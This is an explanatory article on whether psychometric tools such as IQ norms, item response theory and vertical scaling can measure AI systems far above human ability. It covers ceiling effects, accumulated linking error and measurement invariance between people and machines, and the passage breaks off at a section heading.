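# Can tests built for differences among people measure AI systems far more intelligent than any person?

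## What do tests of human ability measure, and what do they take for granted?

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and traits. Its best-known product is the intelligence test, in which examiners ask many people the same questions under the same conditions in order to compare them. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed heavily from psychometrics. They give AI systems exams written for humans and compare the results with a human baseline, which is how a sample of people performed on the same tasks. Some AI developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

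Psychologists developed these tools to measure people, who differ from one another by moderate amounts and share one kind of mind. An AI system could differ from any person far more than people differ from each other. The intelligence gap is the difference in cognitive ability between humans and an AI system, whether in speed, number of copies or quality of thought. Whether the human tools can measure a very large gap depends on how they work, beginning with how they convert right and wrong answers into an IQ.

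### From answers to an IQ

Intelligence is a construct, an ability that psychologists infer from what people do because they can't observe it directly. Gignac and Szodorai's working definition, in *Defining intelligence* (2024), is a person's "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring". "Standardized" means that everybody gets the same instructions and procedure, and "veridical scoring" means that experts agree on the right answers beforehand.

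Novelty matters because practice can raise a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. An ordinary adult can remember a string of about seven digits. Gignac and Szodorai cite two students who trained for roughly 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits; one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such training barely improves even closely related skills, such as remembering letters. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, makes a related distinction for machines, between evaluating what a system does and evaluating what it can learn to do.

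Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first successful intelligence test in France in 1905, and it sorted children by mental age. A child who passed the tasks that six-year-olds usually pass, and no harder ones, had a mental age of six. Later testers divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ. An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten had an IQ of 125.

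Modern test makers have dropped the division. They write a large pool of questions, try them on a sample of people, and discard those that fail to separate stronger from weaker test-takers. (A question that everybody gets right is useless for this purpose, however important the skill.) They then give the finished test to a norming sample, a group that resembles the population, and rank its members by their scores. The last step turns rank into a number. Take the person who stands r-th from the bottom among N people. The fraction of the sample below that person is roughly p = (r − 0.5)/N. Let z be the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve's area to its left. Then

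IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. In a sample of 1,000, the person 842nd from the bottom has p = 0.8415, which gives z = 1 and an IQ of 115. The person 978th from the bottom has z = 2 and an IQ of 130. The bell shape comes from the conversion, and the raw scores need not have had it. About two-thirds of people land between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent above 130, because the formula puts them there.

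An IQ is a norm-referenced score, which means it gives a person's position among other people. A criterion-referenced score, such as a driving test result, describes what the test-taker can do, regardless of how others perform. The same answers can produce both kinds of score, such as "defined 45 of these 50 words correctly" (criterion-referenced) and "did better than 98 percent of adults" (norm-referenced).

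An IQ score depends on the population it is compared with. Over the twentieth century, raw scores rose in most parts of the world by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. Test makers reset the average to 100 with each new norming sample, so at that rate someone who scores 100 against new norms would have scored about 106 with the same answers against norms twenty years older.

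The number is also less exact than it looks. A good test has a standard error of at least about three points, and different tests can give the same person different scores. In a comparison of three well-known children's tests, one pupil scored 125, 110 and 105. Even a highly reliable test, one that gives similar results when repeated, may not be valid, meaning it may not measure what its makers claim.

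### The general factor

An IQ summarizes performance on very different tasks in one number. The justification is a pattern that the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *General Intelligence* in 1904. At a boys' preparatory school, he collected the boys' examination ranks in four subjects, adjusted for age, along with a ranking of their musical talent and the results of a test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures agree perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

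| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every figure is positive, and with one exception (music and mathematics), none increases as one moves right or down. A single common factor would produce this pattern. If each test correlates with the factor, and nothing else links the tests, then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with the factor. Tests that correlate 0.9 and 0.7 with the factor should correlate 0.63 with each other, and the test that correlates most strongly with the factor should also correlate best with all the other tests. Spearman concluded that one "General Intelligence" accounted for the agreement between dissimilar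 activities. He found that closely similar activities shared something more, since two Latin exercises had an element in common that two French exercises lacked.

Spearman's chief correlation in this series rests on only 22 boys, and he was much too confident about it. He put the probable error (the margin that chance exceeds half the time) at about 0.03 for the music figures, but the textbook formula gives about 0.09 for a correlation of 0.63 among 22 people. The case for the general factor, or g, now rests on later research. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different cognitive abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, people one standard deviation above the mean on one ability are on average half a standard deviation above it on another. The tendency is real but has many exceptions, so the most influential current theory puts about ten broad abilities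 and seventy narrow ones under g.

Psychologists disagree about what g consists of. Some have proposed the speed at which a brain processes information, and Spearman later suggested a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, whom Gignac and Szodorai cite, thought it a mistake to look for a psychological process at all, since g appears only in the differences between people. One person's set of scores contains no correlations across people, and so no g. But some evidence suggests that abilities have a common basis within individuals too. In a study that Gignac and Szodorai describe, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. When a person did better than usual on working memory, they also tended to do better than usual on memory for events. These correlations within individuals were weaker than those between people, and the nine tests covered too narrow a range to settle whether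 such a common basis exists.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A simple count of right answers treats a hard question and an easy one alike. Item response theory is a family of models that deals with this by placing test-takers and questions on one scale and predicting the chance of a correct answer from the distance between them. The simplest member, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised, is

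P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the chance of a correct answer. Take a question of difficulty 1. A test-taker of ability 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent, and this is what difficulty means in the model: the ability at which success is a coin toss. At ability 2 the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73 percent. At ability 0 it is 27 percent, and at ability 4 it is 95 percent. Each step of one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

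In practice, the analyst starts out knowing only which questions each person answered correctly. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Someone who correctly answers 73 percent of a large set of difficulty-0 questions gets an estimated ability of about 1.

The model is attractive because the distance between two people does not depend on which questions they answered. An analyst can compare two test-takers who never saw the same question, as long as other people's answers tie all the questions to the same scale. More elaborate versions add a number for how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers, and another for lucky guesses. In all of these models the zero is a convention, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty does not change any prediction.

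### Why an IQ of 140 is not twice 70

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without spoiling them. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts, and any relabelling that keeps the order will do. On an interval scale equal differences are equal, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is his example. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and one can change nothing except the unit. (He had a fourth type, nominal, for numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts.)

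Calling one measurement "twice" another makes sense only on a ratio scale. 20°C is twice 10°C in number, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°, so the warmer day is not twice as warm. The same is true of IQ. A score of 140 is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and 70 is 2 below it. On another scale psychologists use, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the same two people score about 77 and 30, so the ratio between their scores rises from 2 to more than 2.5 even though neither person has changed.

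Subtracting scores is not quite safe either. Test makers rank people, which discards any information about how far apart they are, and then space the scores to fit a bell curve. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of that spacing. Stevens concluded that intelligence is measured on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the human attributes that psychologists measure usually exist in an amount that is large compared with the range over which people vary. That is reasonable for comparing people, but saying how many times more intelligent an AI system is than a person requires a zero.

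Not everyone accepts Stevens's scheme as a guide to statistics. Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal scores was strictly "illegal" but often fruitful. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that designers of statistical software were applying the types while ignoring old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Their objection is mainly about which calculations to allow, and it does not give test scores the true zero they lack.

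Followers of Rasch offer a more ambitious reply. Benjamin Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, claimed that the Rasch model produces true interval measurement from right and wrong answers. The claim holds only if one accepts the model's own spacing. If A stands for exp(ability) and D for exp(difficulty), the formula becomes P = A/(A + D). The predictions are unchanged, but equal steps on the old scale become equal ratios on the new one, so one cannot tell from the answers alone which spacing is right. On the new scale, "twice as able" means having twice the odds of success on any question. That meaning holds only if the model fits both test-takers and all the questions, and it is unrelated to dividing one IQ by another.

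### What has to hold among people

Comparing scores between two groups is of little use unless the test measures the same construct in the same way in both, so that equal scores mean equal ability. This condition is called measurement invariance. In the Rasch model, it means that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

The condition can fail in ordinary ways. During the First World War, the United States Army tested 1.75 million men, partly with questions that drew on familiarity with American culture. A recent immigrant could miss a question that an equally able native-born recruit got right. Suppose such a question has difficulty 0 for native-born recruits and 1 for immigrants. A native-born recruit of ability 0 then has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and an immigrant of the same ability has a 27 percent chance.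 Test makers look for these questions by matching members of the two groups on the rest of the test and comparing their answers to the question being checked, and they usually remove the ones they find. This method can detect a question that is out of line with the others, but not a handicap that affects all of them equally.

Test makers also rely on four assumptions that they seldom state, because among people they seldom need to:

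- People share a kind of mind and acquire skills in broadly the same way, so that success at one task is a sign of ability at others. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the case of chess: nobody is born knowing it, so a strong human player must have had the general ability to learn it.
- The norming sample covers the range of ability that the test will meet. A rank needs people to rank against.
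- The examiners know the right answers, and can recognise one when a test-taker gives it.
- The score predicts results in life. Gignac and Szodorai note that intelligence forecasts a wide array of outcomes better than any particular achievement does, and schools and employers use the tests largely for the sake of such predictions.

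## What happens to a human scale above the range it was built on?

An AI system far more able than any person would fall outside the range of every norming sample. Suppose that it has more of the same ability that people have, and that nothing else about the test goes wrong. An IQ score would still fail, because it ranks the system against people and the system would be above all of them. An item response scale works at somewhat higher levels of ability, but it fails once the system answers every item correctly, because there are then no wrong answers to help estimate its ability.

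### Norms run out

An IQ expresses how rare a performance is, so the size of the population limits the highest IQ anyone can have. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the rarest possible performance is one in 8.2 billion. That fraction of the area under the bell curve lies to the right of z = 6.33, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. The ranking formula given earlier puts the top person at 197 because it subtracts half a place.

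| IQ | z | One person in |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.0 | 44 |
| 145 | 3.0 | 741 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 20 million |
| 195 | 6.3 | 8 billion |
| 210 | 7.3 | 9 trillion |
| 6,455 | 423.7 | 10^38,980 |

The last row uses a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom once chose to illustrate a score nobody could interpret. For large z, the fraction of the curve beyond z is close to

exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

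With z = 423.7, z²/2 is about 89,750. Dividing by 2.303 converts this to a power of ten, 38,977, and the denominator adds another three, so the rarity is about one in 10^38,980. For comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Some proposals for AI scales use the logarithm of the rarity, which makes such numbers easier to write.

IQ is based on rank, so a system that outscored every living person would get an IQ of about 195 whether it answered one more question correctly than the best person or a thousand more. Extending the bell curve would give larger numbers, but there are no human scores above that point to check them against.

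In practice, the data behind the norms run out at much lower scores. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V), a widely used test for ages 6 to 16, was normed on 2,200 children. If they were spread evenly, there would be 200 for each year of age, and the highest scorer among 200 would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 139. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a technical report from the test's publisher, shows that only 16 of the 2,200 children reached 150 on any of the test's composite scores, which combine several subtests. Scores well above that level depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on data from tested children.

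### Information runs out

Item response theory looks more promising, since it doesn't need a population to rank against. Its unit is the logit, the one-unit step that multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 in the earlier examples. (The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and a logit is one unit of their natural logarithm.)

A question tells the examiner most when the answer is hard to predict. In the Rasch model, the information from one question equals P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, is

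standard error = 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P))

A question at exactly the test-taker's level has P = 0.5 and contributes 0.25, the most any question can. Forty such questions contribute 10, which gives a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32 logits. If the test-taker is 5 logits above every question, P is 0.993 and each question contributes less than 0.007. The table shows how a 40-question test loses precision.

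| Logits above every question | Chance of a correct answer | Expected mistakes in 40 | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 1 in a trillion | 0.32 |
| 2 | 88% | 4.8 | 0.6% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.9 | 14% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.27 | 76% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.002 | 99.8% | 23 |

When the standard error is 23 logits, there is usually no measurement at all, because the test-taker almost always gets a perfect score. The usual method picks the ability that makes the answers most probable, and for a perfect score no such ability exists. An ability of 10 makes a perfect score more probable than 5 does, 100 more than 10, and so on without end. *Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010), a teaching module for test developers, notes that this estimate does not exist for perfect scores or for scores of zero.

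The alternative is to start with an assumption about how ability is spread in the population and adjust it using the test-taker's answers. This always produces a number, but Tong and Kolen warn that such estimates move toward the assumed average and depend on the starting assumption, and at the ceiling they depend on little else. For a perfect score on 40 questions of difficulty 0, the most probable ability is about 2.6 if the analyst assumes that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 logit. If the assumed standard deviation is 5 instead, the same answers give an ability of about 5.2.

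Percentage scores hide how imprecisely a test measures very high ability. Tong and Kolen point out that measurement error in a simple count of right answers is small for very high scores, whereas error in estimated ability is large there. A test-taker 5 logits above the questions gets 39 or 40 out of 40 about 97 percent of the time. Repeated testing would give very stable scores, but a test-taker 8 or 80 logits above the questions would score much the same.

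Adding more easy questions is a poor way to recover precision. Matching the precision of 40 questions at the right level takes about 1,500 questions that are 5 logits too easy, or about 220,000 that are 10 logits too easy. At 10 logits, the test-taker misses roughly one question in 22,000. Very few answer keys are that accurate, so most of the apparent mistakes would be errors in the key.

These figures also assume that the Rasch curve keeps its shape far from the middle, where test makers have never needed to check it. An older model uses the area under a bell curve instead of the logistic formula. After suitable rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so they can hardly be distinguished with an ordinary test. At 10 logits, however, the bell-curve model predicts one mistake in nearly 500 million questions, while the Rasch model predicts one in 22,000.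 *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026), on estimating the ability of whole groups from very short tests, uses a similarly steep model, in which error variance grows exponentially with the square of the mismatch between the questions and the group, rather than with the mismatch itself as in the Rasch model.

Psychometricians call this loss of information at the top a ceiling effect, and their first response is to write harder questions. That can work for AI systems too, but only if the questions are harder for the AI as well as for people. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports on a battery of nine subtests, each running from easier to harder questions. The models' average accuracy was near the ceiling when the analysis covered only the first third of the questions, and fell as harder ones were included. Vocabulary was the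 exception. Its later questions used rarer English words, which the models found about as easy as the common ones.

### The mental-age quotient

Psychologists have had to measure people beyond the top of a scale before. The original intelligence quotient, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, worked fairly well for bright children because examiners could compare them with older children. An eight-year-old who performed like an average sixteen-year-old had a quotient of 200, and examiners had seen that level of performance many times in sixteen-year-olds.

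The mental-age quotient broke down for adults because average performance on these tests stops rising around the end of adolescence. If the average levels off at 16, an ordinary 40-year-old has a mental age of 16 and a quotient of 16/40 × 100, or 40. Testers therefore divided every adult's mental age by a fixed number, such as 15 or 16. This gave the average adult a sensible score, but it didn't solve the problem for above-average adults, because no older age group performs at their level on average. A tester could assign a mental age of 22, but the average 22-year-old would not reach it.

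The American psychologist David Wechsler dropped the quotient for his adult test of 1939 and used the deviation score, 100 + 15z, which compares people with others of their own age. This made the scale work for adults, but the number no longer described a level of performance, as mental age had. Mental age could rise as long as somebody older and better was available for comparison, whereas a deviation score gives a position among contemporaries and so stops at the most able of them. Wechsler's change, sometimes used as a model for repairing broken scales, offers little help with a machine because extending a scale upward requires the connection to a level of performance that he gave up.

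### Extended norms for gifted children

Specialists in gifted education have also run into the ceiling of modern tests. Ordinary WISC-V subtest scores stop at 19, three standard deviations above the mean of 10. When a child scores 19 on several subtests, the scores don't show how far above that level the child is. Raiford and colleagues raised the top subtest score to 28 and the top composite score to 210 at the request of the US National Association for Gifted Children.

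If scores follow the bell curve, one child in a billion would get a subtest score of 28, and one in 9 trillion, about a thousand times the number of people alive, would get a composite of 210. No sample could include children that rare, so the extension relied on points still available on the existing questions. How far it extends the scale depends on how many of those points were left.

The Similarities subtest, which asks how two things are alike and has a maximum of 46 points, shows this. A child who has just turned six needs 29 or 30 points for the old top score of 19, which leaves about 16 points to distinguish exceptional children from very able ones. With 44 points, that child gets a 28. A child of eleven and a half needs 42 points for a 19, which leaves only four, and gets just a 23 for a perfect paper. Each of those four points raises the child's score by a third of a standard deviation,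 so one lucky answer matters a good deal. Raiford and colleagues therefore consider the extended norms most useful for younger children.

They also had to find children to try the norms on, which helps explain why the norms appeared five years after the test. Psychologists contributed 108 usable cases, with an average age of 9.6 years. Under the extended norms, the children's average Full Scale IQ rose from 134.9 to 136.3, and about 43 percent of them gained. The highest Full Scale IQ rose from 156 to 162, and the highest verbal comprehension score rose from 155 to 180.

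Raiford and colleagues conclude that the new norms distinguish better among highly gifted children. The wider spread of scores is rather weak evidence for this, because any rule that awards extra points at the top will widen the spread. Evidence that children who score 160 later do things that children who score 150 can't would be more convincing. The specialists confirmed that the scores were as they expected, which is some reassurance about the range up to 162. The Full Scale table continues to 210, but no child in the sample scored above 162.

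Another approach is to borrow a different age group's norms. Harcourt Assessment's *DAS-II Extended Verbal, Nonverbal, and Spatial Cluster Scores* (2007) has the examiner score a child's subtests against a reference age group, such as children of about three and a half, and then convert the total using a column for the child's actual age. This is close to the idea of mental age, and it likewise requires the publisher to have tested children at both levels.

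### Linking one school grade to the next

The most thorough attempts to extend a scale come from school testing. A mathematics test that suits eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, yet officials want to know how much pupils learn between those ages. Vertical scaling puts the tests for successive grades on one scale by including some of the same questions in neighboring tests. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, published a version in 1925, and most programs now use item response theory.

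Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, works through an example with 1,000 simulated pupils in each of grades 3 to 6. Each pupil takes a 20-question test that shares 10 questions with the test for the grade below or above. The software analyzes each grade separately and sets that grade's average ability to 0, so a shared question gets a different difficulty in each analysis. Suppose its difficulty is 0.9 logits among third-graders and 0.1 among fourth-graders. The question hasn't changed, so the fourth-graders must be 0.8 logits more able on average.

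Averaging over the 10 shared questions gives the size of each step, and adding the steps gives the whole climb.

| Step | True gain (logits) | Estimated gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Grade 4 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Grade 3 to 6 | 1.80 | 1.78 |

The chain recovers the total almost exactly. Briggs made the conditions favorable: the simulated pupils obey the Rasch model perfectly, and he chose questions that pupils in each grade get right about half the time. Real pupils fit the model less well, but the example shows that a scale can extend well beyond the group it started with. Sixth-graders never answer the ten easiest third-grade questions, yet their scores are still comparable with third-graders' scores.

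Linking tests into one scale requires each link to join groups close enough in ability for the same questions to suit both. Norway gives national numeracy tests in grades 5 and 8, but not in grades 6 and 7. In *Numeracy across grades*, Ræder, Andersson and Olsen (2022) connected the two tests by giving samples of pupils in grades 6 and 7 a linking test suited to their level. This required no new questions, but it depended on having pupils in the grades between the two tests.

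Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score Scale*, examined how much the finished scale depends on technical choices. They built eight scales from the same Colorado pupils' answers to state reading tests between 2003 and 2006, with an average of more than 55,000 pupils per test. The scales differed in the item response model, the linking method and the way of estimating each pupil's ability. All eight were professionally defensible, but the growth they showed from one grade to the next differed by as much as 0.2 standard deviations.

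The ranking of schools by how much they improved their pupils' reading held up much better, with an average correlation of 0.95 between scales. For anyone extending a scale, this means that order is less sensitive than distance to how the scale is built. The choice of scale still affected schools near the boundaries between categories. When Briggs and Weeks compared two of the scales for grade 5, 155 of 950 schools moved between "average" and either "effective" or "ineffective".

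Test makers can even set the shape of the growth curve. Tong and Kolen describe how the developers of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, a long-running American series, decide beforehand how much the typical pupil gains each year and build the scale to match. The developers assume that yearly gains shrink as children get older, so an analyst who found shrinking gains in the scores would only be finding that assumption.

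A more troubling result for extending a scale upward is that measured growth can depend on which questions link the levels. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) used mathematics results from grades 3 to 7 and linked each pair of grades in different ways. Growth looked much larger with questions from the upper grade's test than with questions from the lower grade's, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade questions also seemed more likely to work differently in the two grades. Teaching is a plausible reason, since a fourth-grader may miss a fifth-grade question because nobody has covered the topic yet. Anyone extending a scale upward will want to use the harder questions, which look less trustworthy here.

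### How errors build up along a chain

Each link contains some error, and every later link inherits it. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, derived a formula for the total and concluded that after many links it can no longer be neglected beside the ordinary measurement error of the test. (Equating is the linking of test versions meant to be equally difficult.)

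Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, looked for the effect in data from 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admission test. When they linked each version to just one earlier version, the scores drifted further from the official ones as the chain grew. They explained the drift as a random walk, with each link adding a small error in an unpredictable direction. Linking each version to several earlier ones can slow the drift, and Battauz (2011), in *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating*, worked out how to average the results when several chains connect the same two tests. The SAT is a fairly easy case because every version aims at the same level and the students are much alike from year to year.

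Random errors partly cancel, so the typical total error grows only with the square root of the number of links. With 1,000 test-takers on each side and 10 well-matched questions, one link has a random error of roughly 0.03 logits. Climbing 10 logits in steps of 0.6 takes 17 links, so the accumulated error is about 0.03 × √17, or 0.12 logits, which would be small enough for a very good measurement.

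Systematic errors are much worse because they are all in the same direction. If every link in that chain were 0.1 logits too long, the total would be 1.7 logits too high, and adding test-takers would not reduce the error. The choice of linking questions can cause this kind of error, and so can a gradual change in what the tests measure, which Briggs and Weeks, following an earlier researcher, call construct shift. For example, a reading test may largely measure word recognition in grade 3 and the ability to follow an argument in grade 7. Neighboring tests can look similar enough even when the tests at the two ends of the chain measure rather different things.

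Errors of this kind are also hard to catch. Gafni and Melamed, in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, linked a test back to itself through a chain of other tests. A perfect chain would return every score unchanged, so any difference is error. This is a good check for random error, but a chain that went up through the school grades and back down could pass it even if every step up were too long, as long as the steps down were too long by the same amount.

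AI researchers already face the linking problem when they revise a test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares seven systems that METR measured on both the original and the revised version of its task set. One doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to an estimated 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If the revision had multiplied all horizons by the same constant, one doubling on the old version would correspond to one on the new.

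This makes little difference over a short range. But ten doublings on the old version, a factor of about 1,000, would correspond to a factor of about 4,300 on the new one, with an interval of about 1,200 to 15,000. Seven shared systems are too few to give a precise estimate over so long a range, and the calculation also assumes that the relation stays the same beyond the measured range.

### The conditions for a successful extension

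The extensions that worked all had test-takers at the new level. A young child's mental age could be defined by comparison with older children, but the scale failed for adults above the point where no older group performed better. The extended WISC-V norms have some support up to a score of 162, where the gifted sample ends. School scales are based on thousands of pupils in every grade.

They also needed questions that both of two neighboring groups would sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. Two distant groups are hard to link directly, without intermediate groups. Suppose the groups are 10 logits apart and the shared questions lie halfway between them. The more able group then misses about one question in 150, and the less able group answers about one in 150 correctly. In principle, those rare answers carry the information needed to link the groups. But on a multiple-choice test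 with four options, the less able group would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing, which would obscure that information. According to Briggs and Weeks, guessing on questions that were too hard was the main problem earlier researchers found when they used the simplest item response models for vertical scaling.

Above the human range, the intermediate test-takers would have to be other AI systems. A developer whose systems improve in small steps could in principle build such a chain, with each new system sharing hard but answerable questions with the last. The developer would need many systems at each level, because one system answering 40 questions gives an error of 0.32 logits even when the questions' difficulty matches its ability perfectly. That is ten times the error of a link between school grades. A sudden large improvement would leave a gap like Norway's between grades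 5 and 8, which the developer would have to fill with weaker or partly trained versions of the new system.

The links would also have to measure the same ability all the way up, and somebody would have to know the right answers. In school testing, the answers are known because the adults who write the hardest question in the top grade can solve it.

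## Does a test built for people measure the same thing in a machine?

Even if test makers could write questions hard enough for any AI system, a system's score would still be misleading if it reflected different abilities than the same score reflects in a person.

Suppose a person takes a test of 40 pattern puzzles, each with six possible answers, and gets 30 right by reasoning through them. An AI system's training data included 28 of the puzzles with their answers. The system gets those 28 right and guesses at the other 12, getting two right, so it also scores 30. On 40 new puzzles, the person would get about 30 again, and the system would get about 7 by guessing.

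An AI system can easily score well on a human test without having the ability that the test measures in people. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, warn that training data probably include many psychological tests, or close copies of them, so a system may have memorized the answers. A system could also solve puzzles it had never seen by a method that works only on puzzles.

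### How to test for invariance

Psychologists have statistical checks for measurement invariance. The usual method assumes that each part of a test follows a simple equation:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The loading is the number of points that one extra unit of ability adds, and the intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero. Suppose the expected score on some subtest is 10 + 3 × ability for people and 16 + 1 × ability for AI systems. A score of 16 then indicates an ability of 2 in a person and 0 in an AI system.

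The analyst estimates the equation separately for each group and checks whether the estimates differ by more than chance would produce. *Position* (2025), which opposes giving human tests to AI systems, describes a strong form of invariance, in which both loadings and intercepts match, and a weaker form, in which only the loadings match. Under the weaker form, an extra point means the same in both groups, but equal scores need not mean equal ability. The paper gives the example of a personality test for which invariance fails between people and language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots).

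Researchers can also check a test question by question, as with the US Army's questions about American culture. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for language models that answered the same questions in English and in other languages. In a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48 percent of the questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, after correcting for the general difference between the languages. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. In a broad test of knowledge, 32 percent of the questions differed, with an average shift of 1.5 logits. Across both sets, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 22 percentage points on a question that a model would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

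Those comparisons involve only AI systems, so they are not evidence about people. But they show that translation alone can disrupt invariance, and a person and a language model differ in far more than the language of the test.

### A short program with an ordinary IQ

The best-known demonstration that a machine can earn a human score without the human ability is Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003). It describes a program of about 960 lines that began as an undergraduate project. The program used keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. Given a series of numbers, it checked whether they went up by a fixed amount, doubled, were squares, and so on. If a question asked for letters that would complete two words, it searched a list of about 25,000 words.

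The program's average IQ over twelve tests was 96. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and 108, 84, 60 and 59 on the other four. It did well on questions about numbers and patterns and badly on those that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language.

Sanghi and Dowe reworded most of the questions by hand before entering them into the program. It couldn't handle pictures, and it had no rules yet for several other common types of question, such as finding the odd one out. When they couldn't enter a question with n options, they gave the program 1/n of a point, the average result of guessing. Several of the tests came from websites, whose norms are probably less reliable than a professional test's.

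Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with how IQ scores are usually interpreted. A person who scores 107 on one of Eysenck's tests can also follow a conversation and learn a new job. The program could do neither, because its success came from the programmers' knowledge of what IQ questions look like. It also scored 112.5 on one intelligence test and 59 on another, which a person would be very unlikely to do.

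### Detterman's challenge and the reply

In February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, thought a quiz was a poor way to judge a machine. In *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011), he offered to have specialists build a new battery of tests that would give any computer an actual IQ. He argued that people face the same challenge when they take an IQ test. The challenge had a lower level, at which programmers could supply data and organize it to suit the questions, and a higher level, at which they had to provide all the algorithms beforehand. Only a computer that passed the higher level could count as "truly intelligent".

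Detterman's point about breadth was reasonable, because a program can win at chess or a quiz and do nothing else, while a varied and unfamiliar set of tests is much harder to prepare for. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) agreed that IQ tests were better than single tasks of that kind, but objected that the 2003 program written in Perl had already reached average scores, partly on tests its programmers hadn't seen.

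The organizers could respond by choosing questions that the program failed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, but nobody thinks that reading distorted letters is a good measure of intelligence. Its designers also have to replace it whenever machines learn to solve it.

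Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection was that IQ tests rely on a population. Test makers judge how hard a question is by how many people get it right, and how well it reflects the general factor by how it correlates with other questions across people. Neither result has to hold for machines. A programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. Completing a series is closely related to general ability in people, yet a short program can do it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also saw no way to define an average machine. They preferred tests whose difficulty is derived from mathematics rather than from test takers' results.

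They also pointed out that ordinary IQ tests leave out important parts of intelligence that almost all people share. This happens because test makers discard questions that everybody gets right. Prunty and colleagues see the same assumption in hiring, where employers look for differences between candidates and assume that all of them can see, reason and communicate. An AI system may lack one of these abilities, and a test designed to tell adults apart would contain no question to reveal it.

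Part of the 2012 reply is out of date because hundreds of language models now exist, and researchers can calculate correlations and item difficulties across them as they do across people. They can do this without settling what the correlations mean.

### A claimed paradox

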